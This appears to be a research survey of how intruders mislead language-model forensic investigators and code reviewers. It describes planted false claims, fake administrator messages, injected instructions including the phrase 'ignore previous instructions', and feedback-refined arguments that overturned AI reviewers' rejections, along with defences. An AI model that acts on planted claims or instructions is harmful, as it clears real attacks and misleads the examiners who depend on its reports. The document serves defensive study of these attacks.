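# Planted false evidence and anti-forensics in investigations run by language models

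## How a language model investigates an intrusion, and how false evidence reaches it

Digital forensics recovers and interprets data stored on computers and networks. After a break-in, investigators use it to establish how the intruder got in, what the intruder did there and what needs repair. They work from artifacts, which are readable traces such as files, log entries and values in the registry, where Windows keeps its settings. Intruders know that somebody may read these traces later, so some change file times, edit logs, plant files, imitate other groups and leave innocent-looking explanations.

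Language models now do some of the reading in intrusion investigations. *SherAgent* (Li, 2026) describes the security team of an internet company with billions of users, whose model-based workflow processes tens of thousands of raw alerts a day and leaves thousands for people to sort. A model investigator is a language model that queries forensic or security tools, interprets the results and drafts findings, alone or with a human reviewer. The software around the model, called the harness, controls which tools it may call, what it may write and what counts as a valid finding.

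An intruder can mislead such a system with a planted claim, which is false or misleading content left for the reader to believe. The intruder can also try prompt injection, which is text placed in the data for the model to obey as an instruction.

### One alert, from arrival to report

Suppose that one night a company's web server receives a run of strange requests, and one of the company's detection rules raises an alert. Much of the text that the rule matched came from whoever sent the requests. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) lists the log fields that an outsider can fill in just by sending traffic, without an account or a foothold on the network: the web address requested, the user agent (the line in which a browser identifies itself), the body of the request, the domain name looked up, and the username tried at a login prompt. So the first thing the model reads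 already includes text written by the intruder.

The model then chooses what else to look at. Usually it searches a SIEM (security information and event management system), which collects logs from many machines and runs detection rules over them. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) describes one way of doing this. An investigating model receives the alert text and the results of a broad overview query. It picks from four prepared queries, can complete a partly written database query, and chooses keywords such as "failure" for a text search through the logs. A second model then gives a verdict, which the first model receives as input if there is another round.

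Operating systems and applications wrote the log entries that a query returns, on machines the intruder may have controlled by then. An intruder with administrator rights can delete or edit the entries on a machine. Copies that the machine had already sent to the central store are safer. If the intruder's access did not extend to that store, the copies count as an independent source, meaning a record that the intruder could not have changed with the access used to change the others. Forwarding protects an entry from later changes on the machine, but the copy still includes any false information the intruder supplied when the entry was written, such as a misleading username typed at the login prompt.

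Empty search results need as much care as positive ones. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, replayed four days of recorded company logs and network data through a live SIEM and gave five common agent designs 1,247 alerts, one at a time. An attack had caused 225 of them. Every design missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. When searches for surrounding activity found nothing, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. The experiment involved no tampering with the logs, but an intruder could produce the same empty results by deleting the right entries.

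The sample is narrow, with 220 of the 225 attack alerts coming from two kinds of web scanning, and it provides little evidence about intruders already deep inside a network. It does show that some of the weakness lies in the setup around the model. The same underlying model missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts once Tsegai and colleagues placed it in a harness with a separate challenger, a separate judge and a higher bar for dismissing alerts. This made more work for people, who received 18.4% of the alerts instead of 8.5% to 14.0%.

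If the alert survives, the model can move on to the server's disk, normally by examining a copy through a forensic program. In *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026) used Autopsy, a program for examining disk images, with a bridge that gave a model 18 read-only tools and returned every file as text. Anyone who could write to the disk, including the intruder, may have written those files. The operating system timestamps them, but an intruder with enough rights can overwrite the timestamps, which investigators call timestomping.

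The model builds a timeline from logs and files, listing events in order of their recorded times. The timeline adds no evidence, but a false timestamp in it can affect any conclusion the model draws from the order of events. For example, if the intruder has moved a file's creation date back two years, a program installed last Tuesday seems to predate the break-in.

The model then forms a hypothesis. In two designs that Tsegai and colleagues tested, having the model check its own work introduced more errors than it corrected. Self-review corrected 16 wrong decisions and made 79 right ones wrong. When the model wrote and answered its own checking questions, it corrected 25 and made 132 right ones wrong. The reviewing step often reinterpreted evidence already in the model's context instead of fetching more, so it would probably miss a false record that had already shaped the hypothesis.

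The last step is the report. Breitinger and colleagues think this step matters most, because everyone relies on the report and the examiner may see the case only through the model's output. Automation bias, the tendency to check an automated result less than one's own work, adds to the risk that errors go unnoticed.

A report can mislead without containing a false sentence. Pandey and Bhujang planted a forged end-of-log marker and a benign verdict in malicious log entries, then asked gpt-4o-mini, a small and old model, for summaries. Under the plainest prompt, the model left out the attack, played it down or advised no action in 96% of cases. It rarely used an explicit benign label, so a reviewer searching for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of these summaries.

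### What counts as anti-forensics

Anti-forensics includes attempts to destroy, hide, alter or fabricate evidence, or to defeat the tools that read it. The standard classifications predate language models and differ in how fully they cover deception.

Rogers, in the 2006 poster *Anti-Forensics*, sorted anti-forensic methods into data hiding, artifact wiping, trail obfuscation and attacks on the forensic process and its tools. Harris (2006) defined the field as any attempt to compromise the availability or usefulness of evidence to the forensic process, and named four methods: destroying evidence, hiding it, eliminating its sources and counterfeiting it. Planted claims fall under "usefulness", because a log with one invented line in it is still fully available. Harris treated counterfeiting as its own category, whereas Rogers put misinformation under trail obfuscation, next to log cleaners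 and forged network addresses.

Ten years later Conlan, Baggili and Breitinger (2016), in *Anti-forensics*, collected 308 tools and used them to extend Rogers's scheme. They added a fifth category, possible indications of anti-forensic activity, for software and files that suggest tampering without proving it. An encryption program, for example, has honest uses but should still make an investigator look more closely. Of the 308 tools, 153 hid data and 113 wiped it, while only two fabricated data and one served misdirection. The count probably understates deception, since a text editor is enough to invent a log line.

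Two systematizations from 2026, surveys that classify a field's research by common categories, find that falsification has since become the main subject. Schneider, Ramming and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, found data falsification or manipulation in 42 of 123 papers, data hiding in 29 and artifact wiping in 19. Okoye, Karim and colleagues, in *SoK*, extracted 938 mentions of techniques from 197 studies. Data fabrication was the most common, with 146 mentions, and 61.6% of those mentions date from 2019 to 2024.

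Okoye and colleagues interpret this as a shift among adversaries from erasing evidence to deception. The counts don't fully support that interpretation, because they reflect what researchers chose to study, and 83 of the 197 papers concern images, video or audio. Their other main finding, which is more useful in a live case, is that in 18 studies of mobile devices, attempts at anti-forensics tended to move evidence into databases, logs and caches, where 93 recoverable remnants persisted.

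Schneider and colleagues add a test of intent. Under this test, a hacker who runs a log-deleting tool commits anti-forensics, but a cloud provider that deletes old data to save money does not, even though the deletion makes the investigation harder. The missing records may look the same in both cases, so a gap in a log is a reason to investigate further but not proof of tampering. Schneider and colleagues also report experiments in which students and professionals found it difficult to falsify browser and memory traces without detection, because each falsification created inconsistencies that they then had to repair.

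Their literature search, which ended in July 2024, found no anti-forensics research on AI used for forensics. Rogers's poster had, however, warned that more automated tools are more susceptible to attack.

### Five techniques and three readers

Breitinger and colleagues follow a piece of evidence through the investigation and work out what an adversary could achieve at each stage against the human examiner, the model, and deterministic tools such as parsers. They derive five techniques from this analysis.

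- **Destruction** removes the evidence before any reader gets to it.
- **Hiding** lets the evidence reach the examination, but the targeted reader does not find it. Against a model this can be as simple as a picture of text, which a text-only model cannot read.
- **Obstruction** lets the reader find the evidence but stops it from processing all of it. The classical form crashes a tool. A model can lose evidence when the material exceeds its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, or when a parser silently cuts a file short.
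- **Modification** alters or fabricates content so that the reader, working normally, reaches a wrong conclusion. It includes genuine evidence in a misleading setting, such as a real receipt planted to support a false alibi.
- **Injection** plants content that acts on the reader, either an instruction it obeys or an exploit that takes over its function.

Injection is the only category that had to be added because of language models, and even it has a precursor in earlier attacks on forensic tools. A planted claim counts as modification, as do most of the deceptions that intruders have used against human investigators. Intruders can use those deceptions unchanged against a model.

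Planted text counts as modification when the reader treats it as a claim, and as injection when the reader treats it as an instruction. Breitinger and colleagues give the example of a planted sentence that reads "this file has been verified irrelevant". A human examiner takes this as a claim to check, but a model may take it as an instruction and leave the file out. It is hard to predict which way a model will take it, because instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. Parametrized queries solved a similar problem in databases by keeping commands and data separate by construction, but language models have no equivalent.

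Many real attempts combine a false claim with an instruction. Pandey and Bhujang planted fake messages from a security administrator stating that an entry was whitelisted and should be marked benign. With a plain prompt, gpt-4o-mini labelled 68% of the malicious entries benign. Blunt commands to ignore previous instructions worked on none. The test cannot show how much of the 68% was due to the false claim and how much to the instruction. In one demonstration by Breitinger and colleagues, a note that also combined the two led a model to report photographs of rhinoceroses as triceratops.

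Defenses against prompt injection are designed to stop planted instructions. DataSentinel, a detector from 2025, gives a model an instruction and flags any input that diverts the model from it. An invented maintenance record contains no command and causes no such diversion, so the detector, working as designed, does not flag it. Another method, spotlighting, marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it from the developer's instructions. In its developers' tests, it cut the success rate of injections from over 50% to below 2%. But an investigator wants the model to treat a maintenance record as data, and marking it as data does not keep the model from relying on a false statement in it. Exposing the false record requires comparing it with another record.

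That comparison often fails because the readers do not see the same evidence. Breitinger and colleagues call this a perception gap, in which one reader can see a manipulation and another cannot, depending on where it is and how the adversary hides it. Their plainest example is white text on a white PDF page. A text extractor copies the text and the model reads it, but an examiner who opens the PDF in an ordinary viewer sees a blank space.

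This gap is specific to the workflow, and the examiner can close it by also reading the extracted text. Otherwise, human review offers no protection at this point, because the reviewer checks the model's conclusion against a page that lacks the sentence the conclusion is based on.

### Matching the deception to a question

The five techniques describe what happens to the evidence. Someone reading a draft report needs to know which of its statements an intruder could have arranged, and that depends on the deception.

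Masquerading means giving malicious files, accounts or tasks the names and appearance of legitimate ones. Attackers often combine it with living off the land, which means attacking with tools already installed and normally used on the system. Pseudo-ransomware is destructive malware that shows a ransom demand although its makers cannot or do not intend to restore the data. A false flag is an indicator that attackers copy from another group so that investigators blame that group for the attack.

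| Deception | Question to ask | Likely error in the report if nobody asks |
|---|---|---|
| Falsified file times | When did it happen? | The file seems to predate the intrusion, or to have no connection with it |
| Deleted or edited log entries | What is missing? | An empty search passes for proof that nothing happened |
| Planted files | Who put it there? | The owner of the machine or account takes the blame |
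| Masquerading and living off the land | Is it innocent? | Hostile activity passes for routine administration |
| Pseudo-ransomware | What was the attack for? | Sabotage passes for extortion |
| False flag | By whom? | The report names the wrong group |

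## Do language models believe planted claims?

Language models sometimes believe planted claims, but published experiments report very different rates. Most of the experiments test code review, in which a model reads program code and looks for vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit). The planted claim is usually in a comment, which is a note for other programmers that the computer ignores, or in the description of a proposed change.

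Code review is convenient for studying the problem because a researcher can keep the code fixed, change only the false statement, and count how many verdicts change. The results do not estimate how often an intruder would fool a model that reads logs or a seized disk.

### Prepared claims and adapted claims

In *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) wrote 100 short pieces of code, each with one known vulnerability, and gave them to eight models, once without comments and once with falsely reassuring ones. A typical comment included a claim that the code had passed a security audit, an invented ticket number, and an assurance that another system already filtered the dangerous input.

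The comments made little difference. Claude Opus 4.6 found 95% of the vulnerabilities without them and 94% with them, and GPT-5.2's rate fell from 93.0% to 91.9%. The rate for the weakest model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 with 16 billion parameters, rose from 53% to 58%. None of the eight changes was statistically significant.

The test could still have missed a small effect. Thornton calculated that five lost detections per hundred, with no gains, would give a p-value of 0.063, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Thornton also ran each combination only once, and counted a vulnerability as found if the answer contained a matching keyword. A model that believed a comment mentioning SQL injection, a common flaw in database queries, could repeat the keyword and be counted as having found the flaw. Thornton checked 14 answers to the more elaborate comments and found one such case. The sample comment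 in the paper also ends with an order not to flag the code, so the test did not isolate the effect of planted claims.

Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, got a very different result with real projects. They took 33 known vulnerabilities that 20 projects had fixed, undid each fix, and submitted the change to a private copy of the project's automated review, which ran on Claude Code or CodeRabbit. When the description named only the changed files, the reviewers rejected 29 of the 33 changes.

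Prepared templates did not help the attacker. Alexopoulos and colleagues tested templates that appealed to authority, declared the code correct or misdescribed the change, trying them in every combination for a total of 264 tests. One rejection became an acceptance, but that change was rejected again in all five repeat reviews. Another change, which had passed with the bare description, was rejected when a template presented it as a security improvement, because the reviewer detected that the code did the opposite.

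The researchers then had a model write a detailed argument for each change and rewrite it after every rejection to answer the reviewer's objections. Within ten rewrites, the reviewers had accepted 32 of the 33 changes. They had already accepted four with the bare description, so the arguments overturned 28 of 29 rejections. A single acceptance counted as success, which somewhat overstates how well the attack works. In repeat reviews of the accepted changes, Claude Code accepted them 76% of the time and CodeRabbit 66%.

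*ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) reports both outcomes with the same four vulnerability detectors. The detectors examined 125 pieces of code that could crash by following a pointer that leads nowhere. A fixed one-line comment that the pointer was safe made them drop 3% to 17% of the flaws they had found. An attacking model then read each detector's explanation, wrote ten kinds of comment to counter it, and revised them for up to five rounds. This attack removed 91% to 100% of the detections.

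| Experiment | Reviewer | Did the attacker see its replies? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thornton, prepared comments | Eight models, from a small open one to Claude Opus 4.6 | No | No significant change |
| Alexopoulos and colleagues, templates | Claude Code and CodeRabbit | No | One rejection overturned, but not on repeat |
| Alexopoulos and colleagues, refinement | Claude Code and CodeRabbit | Yes | 28 of 29 rejections overturned |
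| Wu and Nita-Rotaru, fixed comment | Four detectors built on small or older models | No | 3% to 17% of detections lost |
| Wu and Nita-Rotaru, adapted comments | The same four detectors | Yes | 91% to 100% of detections lost |

### Why the results differ

Most of the difference comes from feedback. An attacker who knows why the reviewer objected can invent the one fact that answers the objection.

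Some of the apparent effect is luck, though, because refinement gives the attacker many tries. Wu and Nita-Rotaru's attack allowed up to 60 attempts per piece of code. If a detector cleared flawed code by chance in 5% of readings, 60 independent readings would clear it at least once about 95% of the time. First attempts make a fairer comparison. Across the four detectors, a single comment written in answer to the detector's reasoning changed between 15% and 37% of verdicts, depending on the comment's style, compared with about 9% for the fixed comment.

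Alexopoulos and colleagues ran two controls for luck. They resubmitted the rejected changes with the bare description, and the reviewers accepted only 18 of 290 submissions. They also took 17 changes that had been accepted only after rewriting with feedback and generated ten new arguments for each, without showing the attacking model any objections. At least one argument succeeded for seven of the 17, but none of the accepted arguments passed all five repeat reviews. Rewriting with feedback had failed on only one other change, so the feedback itself clearly helped.

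Model strength explains less about whether a model believes a planted claim. Thornton's weakest models resisted the prepared comments about as well as the strongest, and even the small detectors in *ALIBI* mostly rejected the fixed comment. The review systems that accepted refined arguments used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, which were strong models at the time. Strength did matter when the false assurance was in the task prompt. In a separate test by Alexopoulos and colleagues, a firm statement that the code was free of a given flaw cut GPT-4o-mini's detection rate from 97.2% to 3.6%, but Opus 4.5's only from 95.7% to 88.8%. Newer models may respond differently.

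Plausibility also matters, mostly because clumsy claims attract attention. One reviewer in the template tests wrote that "security engineers would not need to assert their credentials in code comments." Wu and Nita-Rotaru compared styles of planted claim, letting the attacker refine each one and reuse arguments that had worked elsewhere. A fake step-by-step security analysis succeeded in 81% of cases, fake reports from analysis tools in 70% to 74%, a plain note in 69% and fake test results in 46%. One detector rejected the test results because tests might not cover every situation.

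A polished style is not enough by itself to make a model believe a planted claim. Thornton also tried invented sign-offs by named reviewers and false arguments built on real security standards, but these worked no better than the simpler comments. That test covered only 30 samples, which were easier than the rest. In *ALIBI*, the plain note came within 12 points of the best style once the attacker could refine it, so the claim's content mattered more than how official it looked.

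Placement doesn't explain the conflict, since Thornton's comments failed in the same position where *ALIBI*'s succeeded. It does affect which text a tool relies on. When Alexopoulos and colleagues deleted only the description of the change, detection recovered in 12 of 17 Claude Code cases but only 4 of 15 CodeRabbit cases. CodeRabbit still relied on the commit message (the short note saved with a change) and the comments.

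The difficulty of the flaw probably contributes too, because a reassuring sentence has more influence when the model is already unsure. Thornton's samples were 15 to 60 lines long and mostly showed well-known patterns. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, found that information about the code's author changed detection rates by 17.0 percentage points for flaws that require reasoning about program state, and by 8.6 points for flaws with a recognizable surface pattern.

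### Less able, or less willing?

A model that misses more attacks after reading a planted claim may have become worse at telling hostile from harmless material, or it may only require more evidence before raising a flag. The difference matters because an investigator can correct the second problem by lowering the threshold for raising a flag.

The numbers below are invented. A model reads 100 hostile and 100 harmless log extracts under three conditions. The last column is d′, a standard measure of how well a reader separates two groups. It equals z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A value of zero means the reader cannot separate the groups.

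| Invented case | Hostile, flagged | Hostile, cleared | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, cleared | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No planted claim | 80 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 1.7 |
| Model less willing to flag | 60 | 40 | 8 | 92 | 1.7 |
| Model less able to separate | 60 | 40 | 20 | 80 | 1.1 |

The model misses 40 hostile extracts in each of the two lower rows. If only its threshold for flagging has risen, lowering the threshold restores the original 80 correct flags and 20 false alarms. If it has become worse at telling hostile extracts from harmless ones, getting back to 80 correct flags produces about 40 false alarms.

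Shahriar and colleagues tested whether the information accompanying code affects how well models detect vulnerabilities. They gave eight models 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions and the 435 repaired versions, and varied only the accompanying information. The first condition described the code's author as either a principal security engineer or a new junior developer. The second stressed either the benefit of clearing safe code or the cost of missing a flaw. The third included a result from an earlier automated check that marked the code either safe or vulnerable. They also tested vulnerable Java and Python code, measuring only detection.

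All eight models reacted to the cues. The average gap in detection between the reassuring and alarming versions, relative to detection without any cue, was 33.2% for task wording, 23.5% for the earlier verdict and 18.4% for the author. The direction of the effect varied between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected 28 percentage points more of the C and C++ flaws after a "vulnerable" verdict than after a "safe" one, while GPT-5.2 detected 9 points fewer.

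Detections and false alarms rose and fell together, with false alarms changing by an average of 0.994 percentage points for each point of change in detection. Shahriar and colleagues compare the effect to a volume knob because the cue changes how readily a model flags code without improving its judgment. Under one cue, GPT-5.2 changed its verdict on nine vulnerable functions from safe to vulnerable, but it named the real flaw in only two.

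This is good evidence that the cues changed the models' willingness to flag functions, but it doesn't show that their ability to identify vulnerable ones would hold up in an easier task. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, stayed between 0.49 and 0.55. Half of the functions were vulnerable, so random flagging would give 0.50. The models could barely tell vulnerable functions from the rest to begin with, so there was little ability for the cues to reduce.

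The finding is also less reassuring for investigations because Shahriar and colleagues attached each cue to both vulnerable and repaired code, whereas an intruder would attach a reassuring note only to hostile traces. In the invented example, suppose a note makes the model reluctant to flag any extract it accompanies, and it accompanies only hostile ones. Correct flags fall to 60 and false alarms stay at 20, as in the bottom row of the table. Across the whole case, the model becomes worse at separating hostile extracts from harmless ones, even though the note affected only its willingness to flag. Lowering the bar for every extract would again mean about 40 false alarms.

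Shahriar and colleagues also built an attack of this kind from a forged author, a reassuring description and invented scan results. The attack suppressed up to 97% of previous detections, and prompts telling the model to ignore such information did not stop it.

### False assurances and false alarms

*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) comes closest to testing a planted claim on its own. The study gave the model notes that contained no instructions, and compared each false note with a true one about the same operation in the same code. This separates the effect of the falsehood from the effect of drawing attention to a particular line.

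The notes looked like output from an automated code checker. Vulnerable functions came with a false assurance that a missing safety check was present, citing a line number. Repaired functions came with a false alarm that an existing check was missing or gave no protection. The model could disprove either claim by reading the code it was given.

With true notes, the model deepseek-chat found 75% of 83 vulnerable functions. It found 64% with false assurances, which gave it no reason to look for a flaw. False alarms unexpectedly improved its accuracy on 67 repaired functions, of which it correctly cleared 79%, compared with 67% with true notes. The alarm sent the model to the relevant line, where it found the check that was supposedly missing.

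To compare models that flag very different amounts of code, Liu and Gao measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts toward its own claim:

A = [P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true note)] − [P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true note)]

The first bracket uses vulnerable functions and the second uses repaired ones. If models followed both kinds of note equally, A would be zero. Liu and Gao wrote down their prediction before testing seven new models, and found an average A of +0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from +0.10 to +0.24. They published the prediction only after collecting the data, so outsiders can't confirm that it came first.

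False assurances lowered detection by 13 to 19 points in four of the seven new models, but two of the first four models that Liu and Gao tested showed no drop. Those two flagged most functions regardless of the notes, so a false assurance could have little effect.

Thornton's results fit the same pattern. When Thornton gave models a conventional code scanner's warnings and asked them to verify each one, overall detection rose to 96.9%. In an investigation, a claim that something is harmless therefore needs at least as much checking as an alert, but a model is likely to check it less. These experiments scored single verdicts and did not measure how much investigation time an intruder could waste by planting false alarms.

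### Removing a claim works better than distrusting it

Wu and Nita-Rotaru instructed the detectors not to trust comments, then let the attacker refine its comments against these defended detectors. The attack still removed 94%, 94%, 42% and 99% of detections in the four systems. Some detectors' outputs acknowledged the warning but repeated the comment as established fact a few steps later.

A separate first reading did better in some systems. The detector analyzed the code without comments, and a later step received both that analysis and the comments. The attack then removed 50%, 0%, 50% and 96% of detections in the four systems. In the system with the 96% loss, several model roles debate each finding, and the role assigned to defend the code argued for the planted claim. A debate can therefore help an intruder if one side treats the intruder's text as evidence. The challenger and judge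 that helped in the alert experiment by Tsegai and colleagues were not tested with planted claims.

The best defense used a separate model to remove every comment it could not confirm from the visible code, before the detector ran. With this filter in place, fewer than 3% of the hostile comments succeeded against any of the four systems. The test of this defense was also the easiest, because Wu and Nita-Rotaru used comments refined against undefended detectors and did not let the attacker adapt to the filter.

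Removing all accompanying text is a blunter version of the same idea. When Alexopoulos and colleagues deleted the description, commit message and comments, the reviewers accepted only the changes that had already passed with the bare description. Thornton argues against deleting comments because DeepSeek Chat's detection rate fell from 93% to 89% without them, but the difference was not statistically significant in Thornton's own test (p = 0.219). The model's rate was also 89% on code that never had comments.

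An investigator can't discard a suspicious log message, because a planted claim is also evidence about whoever planted it. But the harness can withhold the message until the model has made a judgment from the other records. This approach is inferred from the code experiments and still needs testing on forensic evidence.

Liu and Gao tested a way to keep the claims but limit their influence. One call to the model checked each note against the code, and a second call received the notes with the disproved ones marked. On 300 new pairs of functions, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points (p = 0.002), with no loss when the notes were true. For a second model, the gain was half as large and not statistically significant. Rewording the instructions had initially raised accuracy by 18 points, but that gain did not replicate on new data.

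### The rhinoceros photographs

The closest forensic example is the triceratops note from Breitinger and colleagues. The note was on a disk image beside two photographs of rhinoceroses, and it imitated the output of an automated picture classifier. It contained instructions to disregard the earlier rhinoceros label and to include the correction in the case summary.

An examiner then asked gemma-4-12b, a small open model, whether the case contained any pictures classified as rhinos. The model answered no. It explained that a note had replaced the earlier label, and it repeated the invented reasoning about the shape of the skull and beak.

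The model can process images, but its text-only bridge to the forensic program kept it from viewing the photographs. When Breitinger and colleagues gave it a tool for opening images, it instead reported that the note contradicted the pictures. The fix worked for one of the two models they tried it on.

The demonstration shows that the failure is possible, but not how common it is, because each reported demonstration was a single run. It is also unclear whether the model acted on the note's claim or on its instruction. The question asked how the pictures were "classified", which invites an answer about labels. The model also named the note in its answer, so an attentive examiner could have opened the photographs and found the error.

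In their wider trials, Breitinger and colleagues found that the planted notes misled larger models less often. Many attempts to mislead a model failed simply because it never opened the note.

### What carries over to logs and disks

Some differences between code review and an investigation favor the intruder. In the code experiments, the flaw stayed visible in the code whatever the planted comment said. On a compromised machine, the intruder may have deleted or edited the record that would expose the lie. Many planted claims also refer to things outside the file, such as an approved maintenance job or a test by another team. The claims that worked in *ALIBI* were of this kind, which the model cannot check against what it sees.

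A model can accept a false claim even when it has access to records that contradict it. The reviewers that Alexopoulos and colleagues tested could search the project's history, which contained the original security fix. In one project, the message attached to that fix began with "CRITICAL SECURITY FIX". The reviewer rejected the first attempt to undo the fix, but accepted the change after four rewrites of the argument for it.

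A check can also fail because it finds text the intruder planted. CodeRabbit searched one project for a function that makes user input safe to display. The attacking model had put the function's name in a comment next to the unsafe line. The search found the comment, and CodeRabbit approved the change although the program was still vulnerable. A model investigator could make the same mistake if it tests a planted explanation by searching the disk that the intruder controlled. The intruder may have planted the matching text too, so the check needs an independent source.

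The investigator also has an advantage because an intruder normally plants evidence before the investigation begins and never sees the model's objections. The intruder therefore lacks the feedback that made the strongest attacks work. Results for claims written without that feedback vary widely. Fixed comments and templates had little effect, but the first detailed argument in the pull-request experiment, written before the attacker had seen any objection, overturned at least 11 of the 29 rejections. However, Breitinger and colleagues point out that a commercial forensic product gives every customer the same prompts. An intruder who obtains a copy could test claims on it before planting them.

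A model searching thousands of files may never find a planted note, but it may also miss the attack. In Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception*, a study of hostile code with misleading comments, detection fell to between 12% and 18% for files larger than 3 megabytes, regardless of the comments' content. These files were mostly harmless library code.

The code experiments also test only whether a model clears harmful code or flags harmless code. An investigator makes a similar judgment when deciding whether a suspicious scheduled task is innocent. The experiments provide little evidence about whether a model would accept a false file date or blame the wrong group for an attack.

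None of these experiments put a claim without an instruction into a log, a disk image or an incident ticket. Pandey and Bhujang came closest with logs, but their fake administrator messages also told the model how to label the entry. *Sevra-Bench* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for deceptive text in malicious submissions, but it too concerns code review. Breitinger and colleagues reviewed benchmarks for attacks on AI agents and found none that measures whether manipulated evidence changes a forensic conclusion.

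Liu and Gao's design would transfer well to intrusion investigations. A researcher could give a model the same intrusion records with a false maintenance entry, with a true entry about the same event, and with neither. No version would include instructions to the reader. Repeating each version with and without access to a log that the intruder could not alter would show whether the model looks for a contradiction and whether it changes its conclusion when it finds one.

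## Language models and human analysts compared

Nobody appears to have published a test in which analysts and models read the same logs or disk image with the same planted claim. Testing a model alone would show how readily it accepts planted evidence, but not whether an analyst would do any better. In the existing direct comparisons, people and models judge whether somebody is lying. Early language models accepted more of those statements as true than people did. Later results depend heavily on the model, the prompt and the setting, so the evidence doesn't show that models are generally easier to deceive than analysts.

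### What a background story does to a human examiner

Human examiners are an inconsistent standard for judging a model. In 2021 Nina Sunde and Itiel Dror gave 53 digital forensic examiners the same evidence file and varied only the accompanying story. The examiners, 44 men and nine women from eight countries, investigated a leak of confidential information from a workplace computer. Bastian reports in *New Study Reveals Digital Forensic Examiners Inclined to Biasability* that they worked alone and could not consult colleagues.

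One group read that the suspect had confessed. A second read about a wage conflict in which the suspect had sided with the workers, which weakly suggested guilt. A third read a story that pointed to innocence, and a control group read only the scenario.

Sunde and Dror then counted how many of 11 selected traces each examiner had found. Finding them required only basic skills, yet nobody found all 11. Forensic Magazine's *Study Suggests Digital Forensic Experts are Prone to Bias* reports that about two thirds of the examiners found five to eight, and about a quarter found four or fewer. The innocence group found the fewest, and the group with the weak hint of guilt found significantly more. The group that knew of a confession found about as many as the control group.

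Examiners who had read the same story also disagreed with one another. On the agreement scale that Sunde and Dror used, 0.80 is strong and anything under 0.667 is inadequate. The highest scores were 0.51 in the confession group and 0.44 in the innocence group, both for agreement on which traces the examiners had observed. Agreement was also low on what the traces meant and what to conclude from them.

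The innocence group's result is the most relevant to planted evidence, because an examiner who already has an innocent explanation may search less and never reach the record that contradicts it. But in this experiment the story came with the assignment, not from a file that the suspect controlled. The groups were also small, about 13 people each, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

The nearest equivalent for models comes from finance. In *The Analyst in the Prompt*, Asaad, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had twelve models read 3,575 company filings to the US securities regulator in different investor roles. The role changed the models' conclusions, mostly by changing how they interpreted the same passages rather than which passages they retrieved. Sunde and Dror found an effect on the search itself in human analysts. If forensic models behave like the financial ones, checking that a model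 opened the right files won't be enough, because a story in its prompt can still change how it reads them.

### Who believes more statements?

Truth bias is the tendency to judge statements true whether or not they are. Researchers usually report it as the share of statements that a judge calls true. If half the statements are true, an unbiased judge would score about 50%.

*Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* (Markowitz and Hancock, 2024) compared nearly 1,000 judgments from people and language models. People called 59% to 64% of the statements true and were right 50% to 53% of the time, which is close to guessing. The models called 67% to 99% true. GPT-4 did not suspect deception unless someone asked it to assess honesty. This matters for investigations because models are usually asked what happened, not whether a log entry is fake.

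Those models are now old. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, had an average truth bias of 59.3%, against 71.0% for other models. The lower figure falls within the range that Markowitz and Hancock measured for people. However, the figures for models and people come from different studies, and reasoning did not reduce truth bias consistently across models.

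A model's bias can also reverse from one task to another. Markowitz and colleagues ran 12 further studies in 2025 with gemini-1.5-flash, a small model even then. Neuroscience News' *AI Can Spot Lies, But Not as Well as Humans Can* reports the results. When people described their feelings about friends, the model classified 71.7% of the statements as true. Given video or audio of interrogations about cheating, it judged that more than three quarters of the interviewees were lying. Its accuracy was 15.9% on one set of interviews where people had scored above 70% in earlier studies, so this comparison is also indirect.

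| Comparison | People: judged true | Models: judged true | People and models in the same study? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markowitz and Hancock, early models | 59–64% | 67–99% | Yes |
| 2025 study of reasoning | Not available | 59.3% with reasoning, 71.0% without | No |
| Markowitz and colleagues, feelings about friends | Not available | 71.7% | No |
| Markowitz and colleagues, cheating interrogations | Not available | Under 25% | No |

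Instructions change the bias as well. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026), models called more messages true when given a theory of why people assume honesty. Models told to look for verifiable details became more suspicious in four of five sets of statements. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) found that asking for step-by-step reasoning pushed smaller models toward answering "deceptive", but two larger ones still leaned toward "true" under every prompt. An investigator therefore can't apply a single gullibility rate for language models to a particular product.

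None of these tasks closely resembles an investigation. The judge reads or watches one person's account and has little or nothing to check it against. An intrusion leaves other records, and a good investigator looks for them. Truth bias may predict how a reader first reacts to a planted maintenance note, but it can't predict what the reader will conclude after an hour of searching. The lies also differ, since a log entry has no tone of voice and may contain only a time, an account name and a few words.

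An intruder can also have a model write the innocent explanation. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) had people and Llama 3.3 rewrite statements to flip the output of a trained lie classifier. Each had up to ten tries and saw the classifier's confidence after every one. The model made 90.6% of lies pass as true, compared with 52.7% for people, but it made only 4.2% of truths pass as lies, compared with 52.2% for people. The classifier was small and trained on personal stories, so the experiment doesn't show that an analyst would believe the model's version. It does suggest that an intruder who writes badly can now get a smooth cover story with little effort.

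### How the two kinds of reader differ

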